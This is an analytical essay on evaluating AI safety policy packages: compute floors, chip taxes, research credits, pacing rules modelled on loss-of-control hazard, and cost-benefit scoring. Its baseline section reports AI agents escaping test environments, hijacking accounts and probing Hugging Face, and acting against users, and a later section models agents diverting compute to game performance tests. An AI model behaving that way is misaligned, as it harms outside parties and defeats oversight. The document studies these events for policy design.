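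The starting shares of computing also matter. Gan calculates from one leading developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Because capability research takes such a large share, it becomes the cheaper source of chips for safety research, even if customers could use every freed chip.

Slowing capability research helps less if safety research is unproductive. If safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure to dangerous models outweighs the extra time to learn. Taking chips from customers then reduces the risk more than slowing capability research does.

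In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. If the developer does more of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Early research is worth more because it makes every later model safer. These results assume that a regulator can see how a developer divides its chips among uses and can enforce that division, so they describe what a rule could achieve, not what a grant alone would do.

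### A chip tax that pays for research

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. An appraisal of this package should assess the tax's effect on developers' behaviour separately from the results of the research.

A chip tax makes computing more expensive for every purpose, including safety research. The tax could make developers safer or less safe, depending on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve and how many companies are racing. Like any flat tax on computing power, it gives developers no reason to use the safeguards the research produces.

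In an invented example, a chip tax raises $3 billion a year. After subtracting the costs of lost computing and administration, its effect on behaviour is worth either +$0.5 billion or −$0.5 billion. The first $1 billion spent on research prevents $4 billion of expected harm, but the next $2 billion prevents only $1 billion more.

| Policy | Net benefit if the tax makes developers safer | Net benefit if it makes them less safe |
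|---|---|---|
| Tax alone, with the revenue returned to the public | +$0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| $1 billion of research from the general budget | +$3.0 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| Tax, with all $3 billion spent on research | +$2.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Tax, with $1 billion spent on research and the rest returned | +$3.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |

If the tax makes developers safer, the best policy includes it but spends only a third of the revenue on research. If the tax makes them less safe, the government should fund the research without the tax. Earmarking all the revenue is never the best option here, because the amount a tax raises is unrelated to how much research is worth doing. Revenue from the chip tax could also replace other taxes that do economic damage, but the government would not have to earmark it to get that benefit.

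If the legislature would pass the tax but fund no research from the general budget, earmarking all the revenue for research raises the net benefit by $2 billion in either column. An earmark may also protect long projects from yearly budget cuts, and the revenue would grow with the industry. But if chip sales fell because development slowed, research would lose money just when it had more time to catch up.

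*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund to speed up safety research, which developers would pay into from their gains from the race. But a developer could refuse to pay and still use whatever the fund published, so a compulsory levy would be more reliable.

### Tax credits and government purchasing

Arbel proposes rewards, such as tax credits for safety research and preference in government purchasing, where lawmakers will not pass new rules. He argued in April 2026 that rewards suit Washington's deregulatory politics because they impose no compliance costs. Illinois passed its audit law three months later, so the obstacle to new rules is mainly federal. Arbel also expects research done now to produce better standards for later laws and to help courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

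His main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the credit changed which projects they chose, and regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. The companies still had to show regulators that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The precedent is therefore a package that combines a subsidy with a compulsory test, while a credit for AI safety research could pay for methods that nobody tests or uses.

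The cost of a credit depends on which spending it covers. Suppose a developer already spends $200 million on safety research and a 25% credit leads it to spend $220 million. A credit on all of this spending costs the treasury $55 million, or $2.75 for each extra dollar of research. A credit on only the $20 million increase costs $5 million, or 25 cents per extra dollar. The payment is a transfer, but a government with a limited budget would get far more research from the second design.

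Companies could also relabel ordinary development as safety research, since work that makes a model more capable often improves its safety scores too. Arbel proposes audits and argues that diverting a modest subsidy to capability work would make no economic sense, because developers already invest so much in it. But a company can still claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. Making the credit conditional on publishing the results would at least let other developers use them.

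Government purchasing gives developers a reason to apply safety methods as well as invent them. An agency could buy only certified systems, and Arbel suggests a credit of perhaps 10% for private customers who do the same. These incentives would also reach foreign developers that want American customers. If certification brought a developer an extra $40 million in profit, it would adopt the $30 million safeguard it turned down when nothing required it. But a purchasing preference would not affect a developer's decision to build a dangerous model and use it only internally.

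## Limits on development when the value of safety research is unknown

A limit on development, unlike a purchasing preference, also covers models that a company uses only internally. The main argument for such limits is that safety research needs time to catch up. Their value therefore depends on how much the extra time would improve safety, which nobody has measured.

### The proposals to slow down

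In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulation:

- A temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
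- Minimum shares of computing power, or compute floors, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Only 5% would remain for building more capable models.
- A rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to help with AI research. This would slow the feedback in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.
- A cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

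The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if governments can run it well, but also the hardest to run. Under the compute floors, regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals.

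In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case for slowing down. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. But he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

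Amodei outlined possible legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### A model of one developer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests rules like these in a mathematical model. A regulator wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard of irreversibly losing human control over AI and a deadline, so that no level of capability arrives more than a fixed number of months late. The deadline represents the lead over a foreign rival. The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how productive safety research is.

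As in Gan's study of where safety research gets its computing power, the developer starts with 45% of its computing power serving customers, 50% in capability research and 5% in safety research, and development at full speed takes 18 months. Over that period, capability rises from 0 (automated software engineering) to 1 (AI that outperforms top human experts). Total computing power doubles every six months.

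Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model safer. The hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + k·v)·e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly hazard of running the current model, which Gan calls state hazard. The speed of capability progress is v, and each unit of progress carries a hazard k, or step hazard, because a stronger model may behave in ways nobody expected. Moving more slowly spreads the same step hazard over more months but adds months of state hazard. Knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

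Hazards add up over time. If their total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% probability at full speed, which corresponds to H = 1.386. Three quarters of that total falls in the last three months, when the models are most powerful.

Gan also needs a starting value for the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that a good system of risk caps would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. To achieve it, each month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. He calls this the fitted productivity and expresses other values as fractions of it.

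### Six rules

Gan compares six rules, which differ in whether they slow development and whether they increase safety research.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Slows development | Adds safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Pause with safety work | Stop capability research and move its computing power to safety research | Yes | Yes |
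| All-customer pause | Use all computing power to serve customers | Yes | No, and existing safety projects lose their computing power |
| Model lag | Use only older models for capability research | Yes | No |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research | No | Yes |
| Hazard ceiling | Slow down enough to keep the hazard below a set level | Yes | Yes, because Gan moves the freed research computing to safety |

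Compute floors and the pause with safety work are packages in the sense used so far, because each both limits development and supplies research. An all-customer pause and a model lag only limit development. The safety floor only supplies research, with computing power from customers, one of the two sources compared earlier.

The hazard ceiling also differs from the other rules in what it leaves uncertain. If safety research turns out to be weak, a developer under a ceiling has to wait longer, while under a fixed division of computing power development takes the same time but the risk is higher. This resembles Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities.

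### The minimum productivity

The two promises conflict when safety research is weak, because the developer needs more time to make its final model safe than the deadline allows. Gan proves that no rule can keep both promises unless productivity, a, satisfies

a ≥ ln(h₁/c) / [σ·y·(T + L)]

The numerator is the safety knowledge that the final model needs. It depends on h₁, the state hazard of that model without safety knowledge, and the ceiling, c. The denominator is the most knowledge the developer could produce in the time available at the fitted productivity. T is the length of development at full speed, L is the permitted delay, σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual safety share, and y is how many times faster the developer learns when it uses all its computing power for safety.

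In the scenario, h₁ is 2.82 a month and the ceiling is 0.0492, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The final model's hazard therefore has to fall by a factor of about 57, and ln(57) is about 4.05.

With the usual safety share of computing power, σ is 0.086 a month. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Using all computing power for safety therefore multiplies the share by 20 but learning by only 2.74. At the fitted productivity, the developer gains at most about 0.236 a month and needs at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05. It has 30 months, 18 for development and 12 of permitted delay, so the minimum productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

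This minimum is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. It also depends heavily on the lead over the rival. If the permitted delay were six months instead of twelve and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would rise to 0.72.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan then looks for a plan that keeps both promises. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. After that, it follows the original development path exactly one year late. Its total computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original capability research with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

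The plan needs slightly more knowledge than the minimum because the final model has step hazard as well as state hazard. The two are equal in the scenario, so the hazard has to be halved once more, which raises the knowledge required from 4.05 to 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the plan would produce about 6.85 of knowledge in 30 months. It therefore keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value (4.74/6.85). Nobody knows whether any rule works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

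If productivity equals its fitted value, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance, and the chance at full speed is above 75%. Most of this safety comes from the plan rather than the ceiling, because a hazard that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

The plan relies on lessons from today's weaker models still being useful for much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value. Amodei's objection to a slowdown in 2023 was a version of this problem. When Gan assumes both that half of the knowledge is lost and that research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. With either change alone,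 it is still best to start at or near the beginning.

### The price in lost services

Under the plan, customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30, so they lose all the services they would have had in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13% of the value, because most of it comes late, as computing power grows and the models improve. At full speed, five years of services are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two years.

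Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers would need only 7.5 months of learning. The developer would then use 21% of its computing power for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. In this scenario, the evidence would save customers almost 9% of five-year services, and an appraisal of safety testing or incident reporting could include this benefit.

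Gan reports lost services and risk separately, without converting the risk into money, and leaves out the cost of running and enforcing the rules. His comparison is therefore not a full cost-benefit analysis, and it cannot show whether the reduction in risk is worth losing 13% of services.

He also counts services as though they would continue after a catastrophe. If they would stop, full-speed development would give customers on average only about a quarter of the five-year value. The plan would give them about 80%, because it would deliver 87% of the value with a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. On that assumption, the plan is better for customers even without counting the value of lives.

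### When slowing down raises the risk

Suppose that running a model carries a hazard of 1% a month, and that the step to the next model adds 3% however long it takes. A developer that takes three months accumulates a hazard of 6%, and one that takes six months accumulates 9%. The slower developer is safer only if its extra research reduces both hazards by more than a third. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down only prolongs exposure to the current model's hazard.

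Gan proves that if safety research produces nothing and running the models carries some hazard, lowering a constant share for capability research always increases the total hazard. In the scenario, the compute floors cut that share from 50% to 7.7% and extend development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research is useless, they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The model lag raises it more, by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

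In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. This is because the first AI system is fairly safe to keep running, and because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets the developer move through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the risk of waiting outweighs this gain. A pause that begins in month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

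Critics see the same growth in computing power as a danger, which they call compute overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended, though it considers this less of a problem for a domestic slowdown. Gan's early pause looks safe partly because he assumes that step hazard rises in proportion to speed, so a developer moving twice as fast faces twice the hazard for half as long. If doubling the speed more than doubled the hazard, the rush after a pause could make the pause harmful. He acknowledges this limitation.

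### How the rules perform when the assumptions change

Gan tests the rules in ten versions of the safety technology. Besides the main scenario, in some versions research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive, becomes more productive as models improve, or grows with computing power. In others, knowledge loses some of its value, some safety research also advances capability, or danger continues after development ends. Every rule except the safety floor causes a year of delay. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is always 75%.

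| Rule | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, main scenario | Smallest fall in the ten versions | Largest fall | Versions in which the chance rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 points | 15.3 | 70.9 | 0 |
| Pause with safety work | 54.8 points | 20.8 | 67.8 | 0 |
| Safety floor | 29.1 points | 7.4 | 43.7 | 0 |
| All-customer pause | 12.3 points | 6.4 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Hazard ceiling | 10.5 points | −24.5 (a rise) | 73.7 | 4 |
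| Model lag | 6.8 points | −12.1 (a rise) | 36.0 | 3 |

The rules that combine a limit with early safety research are the most reliable. The hazard ceiling has both the best and the worst single result because it doesn't delay development until the hazard reaches the limit. Delaying this late is harmful if research is weak, but useful if research becomes more productive with stronger models or with more computing power. In those two cases, the ceiling does slightly better than the compute floors.

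Gan's results are relevant to a disagreement about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project criticises fixed compute shares because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. It expects time to be more valuable later, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's results support that view only in some versions, and a regulator would not know in advance which version was true.

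The table does not show whether the compute floors reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than the sum of their parts' separate effects, because Gan does not test the limit on development by itself. His equations can be used to calculate that case. Capability research again gets 7.7% of computing power, safety research keeps its usual 5%, and customers get the rest. The following table gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe in percentage points.

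| Productivity of safety research | Development limit alone | Safety floor alone | Both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 28 | 29 | 59 | +2 |
| Half the fitted value | 11 | 15 | 35 | +9 |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 3 | 7 | 15 | +5 |
| Zero | −5 (a rise) | 0 | −5 (a rise) | 0 |

The interaction is positive in every row except the last, because a slower schedule gives the larger research programme more months to work before the dangerous models arrive. It is largest when research is moderately weak, and the package then reduces risk far more than either part alone. But if research achieves nothing, the safety floor leaves the risk unchanged while the package increases it. These figures measure only risk, so a complete comparison would have to subtract the services that customers lose.

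### What Gan proves and what he assumes

Gan proves the formula for the minimum productivity and the conditions under which learning first keeps both promises. Gan also proves that a fixed division of computing power leads to the same development dates however productive safety research is. These results hold for any numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions.

The 0.57 and the 0.69 depend on two judgments, the 75% and 40% probabilities, because they are fractions of a productivity that Gan inferred from those probabilities. The AI Futures Project offered both probabilities as examples and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also supplied the 18 months and the one-year lead over China. Gan chose to treat the 40% outcome as a 12-month pause, to split the hazard evenly between running models and advancing them, and to assume that faster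 learning needs disproportionately more computing power.

Some of the results hold when these inputs change. Gan reran the scenario with a 25%, 10% or 5% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the two thresholds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69. But he also lowered the ceiling each time, to 0.0018 a month in the 5% case, so the same thresholds apply to a much stricter limit. If development at full speed takes 36 months, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learning first deprives customers of 43% of five-year services.

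Results for the hazard ceiling are less stable. At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points if Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. If he leaves the hazards unchanged, full speed becomes more dangerous and the same ceiling lowers the chance by 5.4 percentage points. An appraisal that reported results from only one method could make the ceiling look either harmful or helpful, depending on the method.

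The model also assumes that the developer obeys and that outsiders can measure the hazard. The second assumption is a serious problem for a ceiling of 1.6% a month, because no existing test measures the chance of losing control of AI. Compute floors are easier to check, although the regulator still has to decide what counts as safety research. The model treats the rival as a fixed deadline, so the rival never speeds up, slows down or copies the leader's work.

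Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output himself. The paper includes its proofs, so other economists can check the theorems. Readers can also reproduce the main results for the compute floors and the safety floor with a short calculation from the published equations. The more complicated simulations would need independent replication.

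### Objections to pacing

Some critics say the proposed slowdown is far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, responds to Amodei that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

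Gan's model shows how this disagreement depends on productivity. At the fitted value, the hazard ceiling delays development by 12 months. With the other hazards unchanged, the delay rises to 33 months at half that value and 76 months at a quarter. Amodei's year or two would be enough only in the first case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

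Other critics fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A slowdown would leave less to copy, and American companies could use the time to improve their security. The argument is reasonable, but the one-year figure is an estimate, and the minimum productivity would be higher if China caught up sooner.

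Companies could also weaken the rules in practice. They could prepare training data before a pause begins, or ask a customer to generate data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. It also admits that a risk cap relies on subjective estimates, which companies would try to influence and a government could use to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk may also give companies too little reason to fund research that takes years.

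The political objections are more immediate. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some readers also suspected that the plan was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. Of these objections, only the governments' reactions affect the calculations, because without an agreement between them, the permitted delay is limited to the American lead. Safety research then has to be productive enough to succeed in that time.

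## Building a model that scores packages against their parts

Gan's comparison of slowdown rules puts no money value on risk. To compare such rules with a tax or a research grant, an analyst needs a model that scores every option in the same unit. A simple version is

V(S) = p·L·r(S) − K(S)

where S is the set of instruments the government adopts and V its net benefit. The chance of a catastrophe under the baseline is p, and L is the loss it would cause. The instruments remove a share r(S) of that chance and cost K(S). The analyst estimates p and L once, but needs r and K for every combination.

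### The baseline and the 2026 incidents

An estimate of p starts from what AI systems already do under existing laws and company practice. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several in 2026. OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face users' accounts and probing the site since May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* reports that the agents also used accounts on four outside services. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents also escaped tests and attacked companies (Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*). An analyst should therefore assume that agents enter outside systems several times a year, at least during testing.

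The published counts measure different things, so a more exact frequency is hard to give. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 cases in which agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 when it published its July figures. It relies on posts on X, so it probably misses many incidents (Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*).

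None of these counts is a rate, because nobody has published the number of runs behind them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could complete the task only by escaping, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Observatory's count nearly doubled between June and July, but some of that rise may be due to people paying more attention after the attack.

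Recent months will also look safer than they were, because some incidents come to light late. Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, describes failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. It reported them to the Canadian government only on 28 September, so an analyst who finished counting incidents in August would have missed them.

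Even a perfect count would be little help in estimating p. Suppose there are 20 serious break-ins a year and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.2%. If all 20 end harmlessly, standard statistics rule out only a chance above about 14% per break-in, 1,400 times the assumed figure. Counting thousands of smaller incidents does not solve the problem, because each is less likely to become a catastrophe. Investigations of how far each agent got, and what stopped it, would be more useful than a larger count.

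We can learn even less about L from the incidents. Reuters writes that they caused no reported damage, although Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and had reported it to the FBI before OpenAI contacted it. Insurers have little claims history for pricing such events. The FBI recorded $893 million of AI-enabled fraud in the United States last year (Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026)), but this is a different kind of harm, made up of many separate crimes.

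A catastrophe would more likely come from many linked losses. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* describes an attack that the security firm Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out entirely by itself. The agent entered through a known flaw and destroyed a company's database, and an attacker could cheaply repeat this against thousands of others. These cases suggest how a large loss might happen, but they don't provide an estimate of its size.

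The baseline also has to include how companies are already responding. OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models until it has stronger safeguards and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a testing rule would have delayed the same model, that delay doesn't count as a benefit of the rule unless OpenAI would otherwise have ended it too early.

### Options, costs and effects

Three instruments that can each be present or absent give eight options, including doing nothing. If each can be absent, weak or strong, there are 27. Ten instruments that are either present or absent give 1,024.

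An analyst can estimate the cost of each instrument by adding up its parts. Suppose new AI models bring their users and makers $100 billion a year in net value, and a testing rule delays them by two months. The delay costs about $17 billion, and staff time and computing add another $3 billion, for a total of $20 billion. Most of that cost comes from the delay. A package can cost less than the sum of its instruments. If a charge on risk would also have led developers to wait the same two months, a package with both instruments causes that delay only once.

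The share of risk that an instrument removes is harder to estimate, but the analyst can break it into questions that experts can answer separately. Suppose a testing rule covers developers responsible for 90% of the risk, 80% of them comply properly, the tests detect half of the dangerous models, and developers fix or withhold 70% of those. The rule then removes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 25%, of the risk.

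The 2026 incidents provide evidence about detection. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It then took about ten days to connect the escaped agents with its own tests. An analyst should therefore be reluctant to assume that developers notice most failures without outside help.

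Where evidence is missing, some researchers ask AI models for estimates. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, did this for an economic model in which AI agents may spend computing power on unauthorised tasks. The estimates implied that agents would do relatively little of this for now. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. It makes assumptions easier to inspect, but the estimates are an AI model's guesses rather than measurements.

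### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The baseline chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $200 billion. Every sum is already a present value. A government is considering three instruments:

- a testing rule that costs $20 billion and cuts the risk by 25%;
- a charge on risky releases that costs $15 billion and cuts it by 15%;
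- research funding that costs $10 billion and cuts it by 10%.

The $15 billion is the value of cancelled products plus the expense of collecting the charge, not the payments. If the revenue paid for more regulators, as Faivre and Cen suggest, that benefit would appear in this model as a larger risk reduction from testing.

If the instruments' effects are independent, each removes its percentage of the risk the others leave. Together, the three leave 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 57.4% of the risk, so they remove about 42.6%.

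| Option | Risk removed | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 25% | $50 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Charge | 15% | $30 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Research | 10% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Testing and charge | 36.25% | $72.5 billion | $35 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Testing and research | 32.5% | $65 billion | $30 billion | $35 billion |
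| Charge and research | 23.5% | $47 billion | $25 billion | $22 billion |
| All three | 42.6% | $85.25 billion | $45 billion | $40.25 billion |

The full package is the best option, but not by much. Testing alone provides three quarters of the package's net benefit for less than half the cost. Research is worth $10 billion alone but adds only $2.75 billion when added last, because the other two instruments have already removed over a third of the risk. The interaction effect, which is the package's net benefit minus the sum of the three separate ones, is −$14.75 billion, even though no instrument interferes with another.

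### How interactions change the answer

The instruments' effects may not be independent. If each instrument prevented a different kind of catastrophe, the cuts would add up to 50% and the package would be worth $55 billion. If the charge and the research prevented only catastrophes that testing would have prevented anyway, the package would be worth $5 billion, and the government should adopt testing alone.

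Partial overlap is more plausible. Suppose the charge works by persuading developers to buy safeguards that the testing rule already requires. Once the rule binds, the charge adds no benefit but still costs $15 billion. The full package's value falls to $20 billion, below that of testing alone, while testing and research without the charge are worth $35 billion.

Research could also improve the tests. If testing then cuts risk by 40% instead of 25%, and research still cuts the remaining risk by 10% directly, the full package yields $63.2 billion. Testing and research without the charge would yield $62 billion. Adding research to the rest of the package now gains $25.7 billion, more than nine times as much as before.

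Some interactions work through markets, so a trial at one company can miss them. In Pinter's model, an AI agent divides a company's AI capacity, A, between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. It chooses the diverted amount, b, to maximise

m·Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the company's profit from the useful work, f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, and m is the share of profit that the company can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every company. Diversion by all the agents together raises that risk.

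If one company pays for verification that makes diversion less attractive, its agent does more useful work. But if every company does this, they compete for workers, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This makes diversion relatively more attractive again and partly cancels the effect of the verification. Pinter finds that more verification does not necessarily raise human welfare if AI capacity stays the same, while a small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. A package of tighter verification and slower investment could therefore raise welfare even when verification alone does not. The result is theoretical, and Pinter does not estimate the size of the effect.

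A second instrument can also look better than it is when it raises the policy's total cost. In Gan's study of where safety research gets its computing power, all the rules faced the same limit on lost services. The best rule that took chips only from customers came within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested that could also slow capability research. When the limit allowed more lost services, slowing capability research added more. An analyst should therefore also compare the package with a single instrument with the same budget.

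### Dividing the credit

A government may want to know how much of a package's benefit each part produced, for example to divide a budget between agencies. The answer depends on the order in which the analyst adds the parts. In the worked example with independent cuts, the analyst can add the three instruments in six orders.

| Order of adding | Credit to testing | Credit to the charge | Credit to research |
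|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, charge, research | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Testing, research, charge | $30 billion | $5.25 billion | $5 billion |
| Charge, testing, research | $22.5 billion | $15 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Charge, research, testing | $18.25 billion | $15 billion | $7 billion |
| Research, testing, charge | $25 billion | $5.25 billion | $10 billion |
| Research, charge, testing | $18.25 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion |
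| Average | $24 billion | $10 billion | $6.25 billion |

Every row adds up to $40.25 billion, but the amount credited to research ranges from $2.75 billion to $10 billion. Together, the agencies would claim $55 billion if each counted its own instrument as the first, but only $26.25 billion if each counted its own as the last.

The average in the bottom row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. For an instrument i in a package of n instruments, it is

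φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!]·[V(S with i) − V(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other instruments, including the empty one, and s is the number of instruments in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the instruments in S come before i. The method gives every order the same weight, so there is no need to choose one. The credits always add up to the package's total, and two instruments that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit.

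The Shapley value is a poor guide to which instruments to adopt. In the case where the charge adds nothing once testing binds, its Shapley value is −$0.5 billion, but removing it from the full package would raise net benefit by $15 billion. The figures differ because the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the instruments could be added, including those in which the charge comes before testing and still does some good. To decide whether to keep an instrument, the analyst should compare the package with and without it.

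### Discounting and sensitivity tests

The worked example ignores timing, which matters most for research. Suppose the 2% chance is spread evenly over ten years, so the expected loss is $20 billion a year, and the government pays the $10 billion for research today. If the new methods reduce risk only from the sixth year, the benefit of research alone falls from $20 billion to $10 billion before discounting. At a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $7.9 billion, which is $2.1 billion less than the research costs. If the economy grew by 2% a year and the loss from a catastrophe grew with it, the discounted benefit would be $9.3 billion, still slightly below the cost.

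Late research could still be worth adding to a testing rule. If it raised testing's risk reduction to 40% from the sixth year, and also reduced the remaining risk by 10%, it would add $16.6 billion of benefit at the same 3% rate.

Sensitivity tests show which conclusions hold under different assumptions. The next table uses the earlier example without timing and changes two inputs at once. Each cell gives the best of the eight options and its net benefit.

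| Chance of catastrophe | Cuts are independent | Charge adds nothing once testing binds | Research raises the cut from testing to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Testing, $5 billion | Testing, $5 billion | Testing and research, $16 billion |
| 2% | All three, $40.25 billion | Testing and research, $35 billion | All three, $63.2 billion |
| 4% | All three, $125.5 billion | Testing and research, $100 billion | All three, $171.4 billion |

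Only the product of probability and loss matters in this model, so the rows also apply to a 2% chance of losing $5 trillion, $10 trillion or $20 trillion. Testing is part of the best option in every cell, so a government could adopt it without settling either question. The charge is part of the best option in fewer than half of the cells. With independent cuts and a 2% chance, adding the charge to testing and research stops being worthwhile once more than about 26% of its extra effect duplicates theirs. Better evidence about that overlap would be more useful than a more exact estimate of the charge's administrative cost.

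Changing one input at a time can miss such results. At a 1% chance with independent cuts, the full package loses $2.4 billion, but it gains $9.1 billion if research also improves testing. An analyst can extend the test by drawing thousands of combinations from ranges for all the inputs, as long as inputs that are likely to be wrong together also vary together.

### Software that searches and scores

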